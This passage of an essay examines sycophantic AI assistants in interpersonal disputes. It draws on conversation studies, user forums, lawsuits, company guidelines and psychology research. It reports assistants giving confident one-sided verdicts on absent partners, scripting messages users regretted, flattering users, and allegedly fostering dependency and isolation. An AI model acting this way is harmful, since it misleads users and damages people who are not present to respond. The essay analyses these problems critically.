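Severe examples were rare. The most common kind, which involved false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, a higher share than for any other subject.

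These conversations were often about people who were not part of them. When Claude encouraged a doubtful belief, the belief was most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. One example was the confident diagnosis "he is clearly a narcissist". When users relied on Claude for moral judgment, the judgment was most often about a person in their life.

In one group of severe cases about romantic relationships, Claude labelled partners "toxic", "manipulative" or "gaslighting", and told users to leave or block them. Some of these conversations lasted more than 200 exchanges. Users usually asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "is this manipulation", and seldom challenged the answer.

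The researchers had no way to check what the partners had done. Their categories measure how far a user hands over judgment, so they can include correct verdicts as well as mistaken ones. A user whose partner is violent may need to hear the word "abusive" before they can say it themselves, while a user whose partner forgot an anniversary needs a different response. Both conversations could end up in the same group, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how many partners an assistant treated unfairly.

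The classification is also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a person might have rated something "mild" or "severe" that the model rated "moderate".

### Borrowed words

In some conversations, Claude also wrote dozens of romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users often sent these with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Personal relationships were the most common subject when users handed over their decisions or actions in this way.

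In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many then told Claude that the message had been a mistake. The summary of these cases includes the phrases "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of these messages made a quarrel worse or led the other person to block the user.

A ready-made message can also mislead the person who receives it. If Dana sent the sister a calm, well-argued reply that an assistant had written, the sister might think Dana had finally considered her objection, when Dana might only have read the reply once and pressed send. The same draft could be useful if Dana worked through it, corrected what was untrue and could defend it on the phone.

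Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in 1.5 million. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048%, or about 720. Some users in the second group had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief that had led them to do it.

These counts are probably too low. They include only cases where the user said in the same conversation what had happened, and many people who regret a message won't go back to tell the assistant. Someone who ended a friendship because of a false belief they still hold sees nothing to regret. But users have equally little reason to report that a message worked and the quarrel is over, so we can't calculate what share of scripted messages do harm.

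User ratings don't help identify harmful conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with at least moderate potential for these problems received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

### Bringing the assistant into the argument

Users sometimes tell the other person what the assistant said. In interviews with young adults in the United States for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), one participant said he used ChatGPT's agreement to feel more confident before a confrontation. If the other person disputed what he said, he could say "we can ask" and offer to settle it that way.

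That offer could make things fairer if the other person also gets to type in their side, but it could also settle nothing. Klem and Peters found that the ChatGPT app often clears both parties of blame when each tells the story separately, so both could come to the argument having been told they weren't at fault. If only one of them has asked, the other has to respond to a conversation they never saw.

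Another participant researched her medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking it. She had told her doctor she was going to do some research, but the doctor didn't know how she had reached her decision, and so had no chance to respond to what the chatbot had said about the medicine, right or wrong. These are individual accounts, so they can't show how common either habit is.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied what users tell each other about flattery, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. One commenter described people who drift away from friends who are trying to help them, and said ChatGPT keeps telling these people that their chosen path is right and that the friends are the problem.

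That is almost exactly what Dana's sister might fear. But the commenter was describing other people and didn't say who they were or how anyone knew that ChatGPT was the cause. The comment shows that users worry about this and gives researchers something to look for, but it isn't a first-hand report of someone leaving their friends.

The same discussions also include more direct accounts that point the other way. Many users reported that validating replies had helped them recognise patterns of abuse, and some credited the replies with saving their lives. In one thread, people argued about a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce. One commenter was troubled that it had flattered her and never challenged her. Another answered that this seemed to be what she needed, and that strangers couldn't know what her life was like.

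We can't use these posts to compare how many people are on each side. A rough count based on word lists found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions and positive feelings about it in about 10%. Noshin and colleagues also searched for posts with words related to flattery, so people who had never thought about the subject would rarely appear. Still, the accounts of recognised abuse are a reason not to assume harm whenever a user and an objector grow apart.

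### Lawsuits and press reports

Some press reports and court filings describe much more serious breaks with other people. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Eugene Torres, whose delusions came up earlier, cut ties with friends and family after ChatGPT told him to have "minimal interaction" with people.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that when Adam told ChatGPT he felt close only to it and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. If the allegation is accurate, the reply discouraged a boy in danger from relying on someone who might have helped. However, neither of these accounts is mainly about an objection to a plan.

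Many more lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. Their examples of harm include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and support for delusions, but quarrels with relatives are not prominent.

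The legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) filed four of the other complaints with partner firms and has described three of them publicly. Two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers allege that the conversations convinced him that life was suffering. In its summary, the organisation accuses ChatGPT of creating dependency, but doesn't say that the chatbot told any of the three to cut off relatives.

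In mid-October 2026, these suits were days old, and the courts had not yet tested their claims. Tech Justice Law expected its new cases to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a San Francisco proceeding that coordinates many of the earlier private suits. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states were due to consider many of the same claims from state governments.

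One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot has told a user to avoid their family, but it can't show how often this happens. It also can't easily show what the user would have done without the chatbot, because people in a severe crisis often withdraw from others anyway. The plaintiff's lawyers also choose which passages to include in a complaint, much as Dana chose what to tell the assistant. OpenAI can dispute those passages and add what the lawyers left out.

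Lawsuits also give a lopsided picture of the results. If Dana's marriage slowly cooled after a hundred conversations in which an assistant agreed with Dana, no single reply would stand out as the cause, and Dana's spouse would have little basis for a lawsuit. If an assistant helped Lea recognise that her partner was controlling her, and she moved in with a friend, nobody would have a reason to sue.

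## Should an assistant raise the concerns of people who are absent?

When Dana asked for help with the café, the assistant could have asked how the household would get through a bad first winter, a concern of the spouse's that Dana had not raised. Whether an assistant should do this is partly a moral question, so it would remain open even if assistants could guess an absent person's worries correctly and users listened to them.

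Raising a concern here means mentioning, without being asked, a worry that an absent critic has or probably has. An assistant can do this without deciding who is right, and can still help with the plan.

### What an absent person could reasonably want

Stanford University (2026) describes one scenario that Cheng and colleagues gave to AI models, in which a user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model answered that the pretense seemed to come from a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. The girlfriend, who was not part of the conversation, might have objected to being lied to for two years.

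Courts hear both sides before they rule, but that standard doesn't fit an assistant, which has no power over the girlfriend. People don't consider a friend unfair for listening to only one side of a story. The comparison with a court supports a narrower rule, that an assistant which has heard one side should not say who is right, and the assistant could follow that rule without mentioning her point of view.

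A better reason to mention it is that she can't speak up for herself, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to. Dana's spouse does know, and can bring up the winter again. So this argument is weaker when the absent person has already objected. It still has some force for Dana's spouse, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant left people feeling they had already discussed a matter enough.

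Dana also has a selfish reason to want the assistant to mention the winter, because half of the savings are Dana's. This reason holds even if Dana owes the spouse nothing, but it covers only worries that are likely to be sound, and some objectors know much more than others. It doesn't justify repeating a small town's prejudices to someone who already lives with them.

The last argument is about scale. A friend who always takes Dana's side affects a few disputes, while a company's default setting affects everyone who uses its assistant. As an invented example, suppose a million people a month bring a dispute to an assistant that always raises the absent person's concern. It saves 5% of them (50,000 people) from a mistake and harms 0.5% (5,000 people), who are trying to get away from somebody. It helps more people than it harms, but no tactless friend could harm 5,000 people. Scale is a reason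 to work hard at recognising those 5,000, and it doesn't favour speaking up over keeping quiet unless the assistant can recognise them.

### Mill, and the use of friction

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for listening to opponents in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth. Even if it is false, people who never have to argue against it forget why they believe the opposite. Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who will defend them as well as they can, not just from a teacher's summary. Psychologists now call such disagreement *authentic dissent*, as opposed to the objections of a devil's advocate who has been told to disagree.

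Taken literally, Mill's argument counts against using an assistant as the spouse's spokesperson, because the assistant has no savings and won't be worrying in January. Mill did allow a substitute when an important truth has no opponents left. He wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. But Dana's opponents are easy to find, and one of them is Dana's spouse, so Mill's argument is a better reason for the assistant to send Dana back to the spouse than for it to argue the spouse's case.

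Lea has already done what Mill asked, because after every evening out she has heard the case against her friends from someone who believes it and argues it in earnest. Mill also spent much of the book defending people who live in their own way against disapproving neighbours, so a user resisting their family can quote him as easily as the family can.

Anat Perry makes a related case in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published in the same month as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Perry is concerned that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. Myra Cheng expressed a similar worry to Stanford University, that people will get worse at handling uncomfortable situations because AI makes it easy to avoid friction with others, some of which is productive.

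If Dana and the spouse talked over an awkward breakfast, Dana might learn how much risk the spouse can bear, and the spouse might learn how miserable the office has become. Neither would learn this from an assistant's polite paragraph about the spouse's likely feelings, which Dana could stop reading halfway through. If friction between people is what matters, an assistant can't supply it by being disagreeable. It can only avoid making the conversation seem unnecessary. More friction isn't always better, though. Lea's home already has more than enough, and her partner causes most of it.

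### Reasons to keep quiet

The simplest objection is that the user asked for something else. Dana wanted a plan for the first three months. But we don't usually mind if a plumber fitting a tap points out a leaking pipe, as long as the tap gets fitted. An assistant can likewise include the question about winter with the three-month plan, without making Dana answer it first.

Users have also often heard the objection already, as Dana had. If the assistant tells Dana that the spouse may be worried about money, Dana learns nothing and may conclude that the assistant has taken the family's side. But Dana hasn't yet answered the objection. If the assistant asks, "How many months of poor takings could you cover?", Dana has to work out an answer and can't dismiss the question as the same old complaint. Lea has no similar question left to work out.

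Others object that the decision belongs to the user. Mill agreed that people should have the final say over their own affairs, but thought advice could be offered to them and even "obtruded" on them. Dana can still sign the lease after hearing about the winter. Dana's right to decide also covers only Dana's job and Dana's half of the savings, and the spouse never agreed to invest the other half.

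A related complaint is that unasked-for criticism is paternalistic. Philosophers usually use that word for interfering with someone's choices against their will and for their own good. One question about winter hardly interferes with Dana's choices, and if the assistant asks it for the spouse's sake, it isn't acting for Dana's own good. But the question can still be insulting, because it can imply that an adult hasn't thought about the obvious. Someone who is gay and has spent years answering relatives' concerns may find that the assistant, which had seemed to be the one listener without an opinion, also has one.

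The most serious objection concerns people like Lea, whose partner controls her. If she asks whether it is normal to want to see friends, an assistant trying only to be fair might say that it is, but that her partner may feel neglected. Both statements could be true, but together they present the matter as a disagreement between two reasonable people, which is how her partner would like her to see it. She may then stay in on Friday to talk it over, and the assistant will have helped her partner control her for another evening.

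An exception for controlling partners works better if the assistant bases it on what the other person did, because Dana could claim one based on labels just by using the right adjective. Lea can report that her partner treats every evening out as proof that she doesn't care, which is worrying whatever we call it. Dana reported only that the family wasn't "being supportive", which describes no behaviour. Asking for behaviour would keep Dana, who wasn't lying, from claiming the exception, but a determined liar could still invent some.

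### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Users can't override the strongest rules. They can override others by saying so, and hints in the conversation are enough to override the weakest.

Users can override OpenAI's rule against sycophancy. The rule is that the model should give the same facts however the user words the question, and act as a "firm sounding board" when a user wants feedback. OpenAI illustrates it with a definition of the electoral college, a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a question about which of two presidents is better. None of these examples involves a quarrel, so they offer little guidance on what the model should do when being frank means doubting the user's account of someone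 else.

Absent people appear in a different rule, "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI added in October 2025 and which users can't override. In one example, a user wants to stop talking to all their friends because the friends never understand. In OpenAI's approved reply, the assistant sympathises, suggests that friends who don't get it right away may still care, and asks whether the user has told them how they feel. The assistant raises the friends' side without being asked, but the rule is meant to protect the user's relationships, and fairness to the friends is a by-product.

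The same rule should stop an assistant from encouraging Lea to drop her friends. But it could also hurt her, because her partner is one of her real-world ties too, and an assistant that copied the approved reply might tell her that a partner who doesn't understand may still care.

When a user asks whether to break up with a man they are no longer sure they like, OpenAI wants the model to say that only the user can decide, and to help them think about what changed. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) similarly said that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons without giving an answer. Neither text mentions the boyfriend's side. The omission seems right in this case because, although he may be heartbroken, he has no claim on the user to stay.

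In the August statement, OpenAI also tests itself by asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This test takes the point of view of the user's family, which is a sensible place to start. Dana's spouse would also want us to ask whether we would feel reassured if someone we loved were the person the user was discussing.

The *Model Spec* guideline closest to Dana's case is "Highlight possible misalignments". In its example, a user who is fed up with their job wants a resignation letter by tomorrow. The assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home, and before writing the letter it points out that quitting without other income could delay the deposit. Under the guideline, the model should mention such a conflict briefly and then respect the user's decision.

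But the conflict has to be with the user's own long-term goals, and OpenAI says these interventions should always be for the user's benefit. Under this guideline, the assistant would have a reason to mention a new roof if Dana had once told it about wanting one, but not if only the spouse wanted it. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI aims to prevent serious harm to other people, but its examples are on the scale of violence and weapons, not of losing half the household's savings on a café.

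Users can also ask for less balance. In another example under the same guideline, a frustrated user tells the assistant to stop giving both sides, and the approved reply is to agree and frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. The assistant still shouldn't tell Dana that the savings will last if they won't, because the request changes only the framing. But Dana could keep most of the spouse's case out of the conversation by complaining once.

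OpenAI has since revised the document twice, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, which encourage the model to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. The wording allows for cases where a teenager's parents are the problem. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. "My family isn't being supportive" is an unsupported premise, so that revision could end up helping absent critics.

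In its April 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic says Claude should not give very confident verdicts based on an incomplete or one-sided account, such as telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The company also acknowledges that backing a one-sided view can create or deepen divides in relationships. This comes closer to recognizing that an assistant can harm a relationship as well as the user.

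Claude's constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training, also emphasises that guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy, according to the same study. In Dana's case, Claude can do both by mentioning the winter, leaving the choice to Dana and helping with whatever Dana chooses. This is harder if Dana says the subject is closed. Claude then can't honestly say that the plan is sound, but honesty doesn't clearly require it to bring up the winter again, and respect for Dana's autonomy is a reason not to. Anthropic treats what good guidance looks like as an open question.

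Both companies discuss the other people a user could turn to, but mainly as sources of support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes guiding users to friends, family or professionals when appropriate. Anthropic found that some users came to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and it acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whom users would otherwise have asked. None of these passages covers a case like Dana's, where the family member who might offer support is also the one who objects.

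### Therapists and the partner who isn't in the room

Therapists have faced this problem for much longer than AI assistants. A therapist who sees a client alone may hear about the client's husband every week and never meet him. Doherty and Harris (2022), in *Relationship‐undermining statements by psychotherapists*, surveyed 101 people who had gone to individual therapy with relationship problems. They asked whether the therapist had suggested that the partner would never change, had a personality or mental health disorder, or had bad motives, and whether the therapist had called the relationship doomed or beyond repair, or had recommended ending it. The former clients reported many such statements. Claude made similar ones in some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied.

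The survey did not include the therapists' accounts, and a client may remember "Do you think he will change?" as "He will never change." The participants were also a convenience sample, so their answers can't show how common such remarks are in therapy generally.

Therapists could also reply that some of these statements are true and a client may need to hear them. Doherty and Harris examined whether the remarks were linked to worse relationship outcomes, but such a link would be hard to interpret because therapists probably make the bleakest remarks about the worst relationships, which would often have ended anyway. The end of a relationship also isn't a bad outcome for a client whose partner is violent.

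*Keeping or Ending Commitments*, an excerpt from Doherty's book *The Ethical Lives of Clients*, describes a case that is harder to defend. Jessie, a newly married woman, was depressed and unhappy in her marriage, though she and her husband weren't in serious conflict. Her counsellor suggested a trial separation. Jessie said she was committed to her husband, but the counsellor kept repeating that she might never be happy if she stayed. Jessie then went to her priest, who offered to help her get an annulment.

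Jessie's counsellor was neither fair to her absent partner nor respectful of Jessie. The counsellor could have treated both of them better by dropping the subject once Jessie had answered, though we tend to think that fairness to an absent partner competes with respect for the client.

A therapist could avoid every statement in the survey by saying less, without having to argue the husband's case. Therapy is therefore a good precedent for Anthropic's rule against confident verdicts, but a weaker one for speaking on an absent person's behalf. An assistant has even more reason for restraint because it may have only a few paragraphs to go on, whereas a therapist can invite the husband to a session or notice over several months that the client has become afraid of him.

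An assistant can be specific about what an absent person did while being cautious about judging the person. If Lea's partner is stopping her from seeing friends, the assistant can tell her that this is a warning sign of control without diagnosing anyone or predicting whether her partner will change.

### Between silence and taking the other side

An assistant could begin by asking what the objector said. In Dana's case, the answer would replace "isn't being supportive" with a claim about savings and winter that Dana and the assistant can check. The assistant doesn't have to guess the spouse's view or defend it. Dana could still answer that the family is just negative, which would tell the assistant little about the objection.

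The question is useful with Lea too, for a different reason. If she replies that her partner calls every evening out a betrayal, whoever she was with, she has told the assistant something important about her partner, which it should treat as information about her situation rather than as one side of a debate. The assistant should also answer her own question first, because replying to "Is it normal?" with a question can sound like doubt. OpenAI similarly recommends that when a request is ambiguous, an assistant should give the best answer it can and ask at the same time, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious.

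The assistant could also raise the concern once and then let it go, which is roughly OpenAI's guideline for conflicts with the user's own goals. This works well for Dana. The assistant asks about the winter, Dana answers or declines to, and they move on to the plan. If Dana later asks whether the plan is sound, the assistant can still answer honestly.

Hearing her partner's side even once may be too much for Lea. An assistant without a memory starts afresh in each conversation, so if she asks on four bad nights, she will hear it four times. Dana can exploit the same lack of memory by starting a new conversation whenever the winter comes up.

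It also seems sensible to decide based on the stakes. If the sister merely dislikes the colour Dana has chosen for the café's walls, the assistant should just help choose the paint. If €40,000 is at stake, even a small chance of changing Dana's mind is worth some irritation. Suppose the café would otherwise lose all the money, and asking about the winter has a 3% chance of persuading Dana to hold back half of it. Asking would then save €600 on average and annoy Dana for perhaps a minute. These figures are invented, but the saving could be far smaller and still justify the annoyance.

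Stakes are a poor guide in Lea's case, however. Her Friday evening is a small matter, so an assistant following a rule based on stakes would rightly not raise her partner's concerns. If she later asks for help moving out, the stakes become very high and the decision is hard to reverse. Under the same rule, the assistant would then raise her partner's concerns when doing so could hurt her most. High stakes are a reason for the assistant to take more care, but they don't determine whose concerns it should raise.

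It helps to separate absent people whom the user's decision affects from those who merely disapprove of it. Mill drew a similar distinction. He thought society could hold people to account for breaking a definite obligation to someone else, such as supporting their family, but he gave little weight to the feelings of people who took offence at how others lived. He compared those feelings to a thief's desire to take a purse that its owner wants to keep.

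Dana's spouse plainly meets this criterion. The sister doesn't, since she has no money in the café, but she may know something useful about Dana's abilities. An assistant would therefore have a reason to mention the sister's worry, but only for Dana's sake.

Lea's partner would rightly claim to be affected too, because an evening alone can be miserable, so being affected can't be enough by itself. The assistant needs to ask whether the decision uses up something that belongs to the other person or breaks a promise to them. Lea's evenings and friendships are her own. If her partner has to look after their child every time she goes out, the partner has a fair claim about childcare, but not about which friends she sees. If she moves out, her partner has no claim to her company but may have one about the rent.

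This distinction handles Dana's and Lea's cases better than the others do, and it combines easily with asking first and raising a concern only once. An assistant following all three would ask Dana what the family had said, point out that half the money is the spouse's, ask about the winter, and then get on with the plan. It would tell Lea that wanting to see friends is normal and wouldn't argue her partner's side.

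The weak point is that the assistant learns about shared money or promises only from the user. Dana might well type "my savings" out of habit, even if the money is shared. The assistant could correct that by asking "Does anyone else depend on this money?", which doesn't accuse Dana of anything and would be just as reasonable to ask a user who lives alone.

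## Can an assistant speak well for an absent critic, and does it help?

Suppose Dana's assistant does raise the family's concerns. It has never met the spouse or the sister, and Dana has told it only one thing about their objections, that the family "isn't being supportive". The assistant might guess that the spouse is worried about the winter. It might also guess that the spouse dislikes change or envies Dana's courage, and Dana could dismiss those guesses without learning anything. People also struggle to work out what somebody else thinks, and psychologists have measured how well they do it.

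### Imagining a partner's view and asking for it

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand others better after trying to take their perspective. Some participants judged emotions from faces or tried to tell fake smiles from genuine ones. Others predicted what a romantic partner or a stranger would like. When the researchers described one of these tests to each of 336 other people, about two-thirds expected perspective taking to improve accuracy. In the experiments, it did not consistently do so, and overall it made people slightly less accurate.

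Perspective taking made people rely less on their own opinions, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In an older study that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had given their own.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

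| Before predicting | Exactly right, out of 20 | Average error (scale points) | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 1.46 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 7.05 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.00 and 6.65 |
| Asked about all | 8.60 | 0.88 | 7.55 |

People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen unrelated statements, and a spouse's worries about money are probably more closely related. Still, Dana might learn little about what the spouse thinks of January from a talk about the rent.

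Confidence hardly differed between the groups. On average, people believed they had predicted 13.7 statements exactly right, but the actual number was 6.2. So Dana can't judge a guess about the spouse by how convincing it feels.

The test favored the people who asked, since they had just heard most of what they had to predict. But Dana could get the same advantage by asking at breakfast.

### Can a model predict one particular person?

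An assistant has more information than Dana does about how people in general react to risky plans. Researchers build *digital twins* to test whether a model can also stand in for one particular person. They give a model a lot of information about someone and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

The best results sound impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins that Park and colleagues built in 2024 from interviews and surveys. The twins matched people's answers to a long-running social survey 86% as well as those people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. Another project collected more than 500 answers from each person. Its twins scored 71.7%, about 88% of what people scored when they repeated the questions, which implies that people scored only about 82%.

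But a digital twin can score well while capturing little about the particular person it represents. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given rich personal data had an average accuracy of 0.748. This was only modestly higher than the accuracy of a model given no information about the person, and not significantly higher than that of a model given only demographic facts.

Cautious guesses score well on this measure. If people's true answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who guessed 0.5 every time would be off by 0.25 on average, for an accuracy of 0.75. Real answers aren't spread so evenly, but the example shows how a guesser who can't tell one person from another can do about as well as the twins did.

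The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, and their average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of 164 measures. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern with personality. Models given either a person's own writing or their personality scores often made predictions close to what they would have predicted for anyone. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

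Guesses near the average are least accurate for unusual people. That may not matter much for Dana, because spouses commonly worry about shared savings. But it is unusual for a partner to object to every evening out, as Lea's does, and a model that drifts towards the average would describe Lea's partner as someone who simply misses her.

### A critic made from the user's account

The researchers built these twins from people's own words and answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that even then, no set of inputs fully captures a person. Dana's assistant has to model the spouse from what Dana typed while annoyed with the spouse. None of these studies tested a model of a person based on a description by someone arguing with that person.

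Dana's account may leave out facts that matter. Suppose the spouse's employer is about to cut jobs, and the spouse hasn't told Dana. The assistant can only guess based on what spouses usually worry about. A better model would make better general guesses, but no model could learn about the job cuts from Dana's message, because Dana doesn't know about them.

An assistant can also leave out details that are in the account. As we saw earlier, about half of GPT-4o's rewrites of Reddit conflicts lost something important, even though it had the whole original story.

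Dana's tone will probably affect the critic too. If Dana describes the family as negative, the simulated spouse may just be negative, without mentioning how many months the money would last. Dana would find this spouse easy to argue with, and the simulation would seem accurate to Dana because it is based on Dana's own description.

### When a wrong guess is still useful

Dana might consult a simulated spouse to learn what the real one thinks, or to find a mistake in the plan. An inaccurate simulation may still help Dana find a mistake, even though it is no use for learning what the real spouse thinks.

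In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to *consider the opposite* while they weighed new evidence on a social issue or tested their impression of someone's personality. This reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, probably partly because most people think they are already being fair, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific task. Dana could try to describe how the café might fail by spring, which requires no insight into the spouse.

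Later experiments used numerical estimates, which are easier to check for accuracy. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, had people estimate a quantity, estimate it again as someone they often disagree with, and average the two. Across five experiments with 6,425 people, they reported that this average was more accurate than one that used an ordinary second guess. Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the benefit was illusory. The original analysis had not accounted for the fact that taking the other perspective helped on some questions and hurt on others, so it overstated how certain the average benefit was.

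The original researchers then tested the method on 120 questions, such as what percentage of the world's tea production comes from China, in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025). The first two experiments had about 2,400 people in total. When people imagined a friend with very different views before guessing again, the truth fell between their two guesses in 36% of cases in the first experiment and 42% in the second, compared with 21% and 18% for a plain second guess. Taking the friend's view helped on difficult questions, where first guesses were far off, but hurt on easy ones. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* also found that the instruction spread estimates out without making groups more accurate on average.

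Suppose Dana's savings would really last eight months. If Dana first guesses twelve, then guesses five as a gloomy friend would, the average is eight and a half, which is much closer than twelve. But if Dana had first guessed eight, the friend's guess would have lowered the average to six and a half. The question is probably difficult for someone who has never run a café, but the imagined friend brings no new facts, so Dana would still do better to check the bank statement.

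### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates to test their plans. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. People who really disagree with a plan seem to be even more useful than appointed critics.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of sincerity. Each participant considered how much compensation someone should get and saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance and presented as coming from other group members. Two members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups, a third member argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third member's arguments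 were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person making them.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that earlier work had suggested an assigned advocate mostly prompts people to think of more support for their initial view. The paper's own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. It measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three.

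The first of those advocates is the most relevant to assistants. Assigning the argument weakened its effect, even though everyone knew the advocate believed it. An assistant that Dana has asked to play the spouse is also arguing on assignment. If it instead says in its own voice that the savings might run out by February, Dana may take that as a sincere warning, whether or not models hold opinions. Nobody seems to have tested whether users respond differently to role-play and direct warnings.

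Charlan Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, "When you're roleplaying, you can't argue with the person who's pretending". With an assistant, the argument may instead be too easy to finish. When the simulated spouse mentions the winter, Dana replies that a friend has promised to help on Saturdays. The simulated spouse sounds reassured, but the real one might have asked who would pay the friend.

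Dana now has a rehearsed reply and remembers winning the argument. If the assigned advocate also led Dana to think of more reasons to open the café, Dana could end up surer than before. The exercise may also feel more like a fair hearing than simple praise would, because Dana did listen to an objection. These are reasonable inferences from the research on assigned dissent, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether people who argue with a simulated critic feel they have answered the real one.

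### AI critics in groups

Most experiments with AI critics have put them into group discussions. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used a language model as the critic in groups making decisions with AI assistance.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied group members who disagree but have little power. One such member said that with an AI devil's advocate in the discussion, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the group was going to make the same decision anyway.

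*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to testing an assistant that speaks for somebody else. In one condition, GPT-4o produced its own arguments against the majority. In another, the dissenting member could also send it arguments privately, and it worked them into its messages as though they were its own. The model's own arguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. Passing on the dissenter's arguments often reduced people's satisfaction and made them feel less safe to speak. Perhaps people don't like hearing their objection in someone else's words, in which case Dana's spouse might not welcome even a fair paraphrase from the assistant.

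The most encouraging result is also the most recent. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members saw some of the same facts about each candidate, and each member also saw some that the others did not. Each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

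In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. Whenever someone posted a message, it scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the best option scored more than 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind. It was not given the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 52 of the 92 groups with this help (56.5%), compared with 15 of the 46 without it (32.6%).

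We can't tell how much of the improvement came from devil's advocacy, because the model gave some groups all three kinds of help and the others none. The groups with AI sent roughly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, so the model didn't simply make people more argumentative. When the model addressed the whole group, members shared more of the facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

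Dana and the spouse are in a similar position, since Dana knows about the shop and the spouse knows the accounts. But in the experiment, everyone who knew a missing fact was in the chat and could supply it, while Dana's spouse was in bed and not part of the conversation.

### Practising with a simulated opponent

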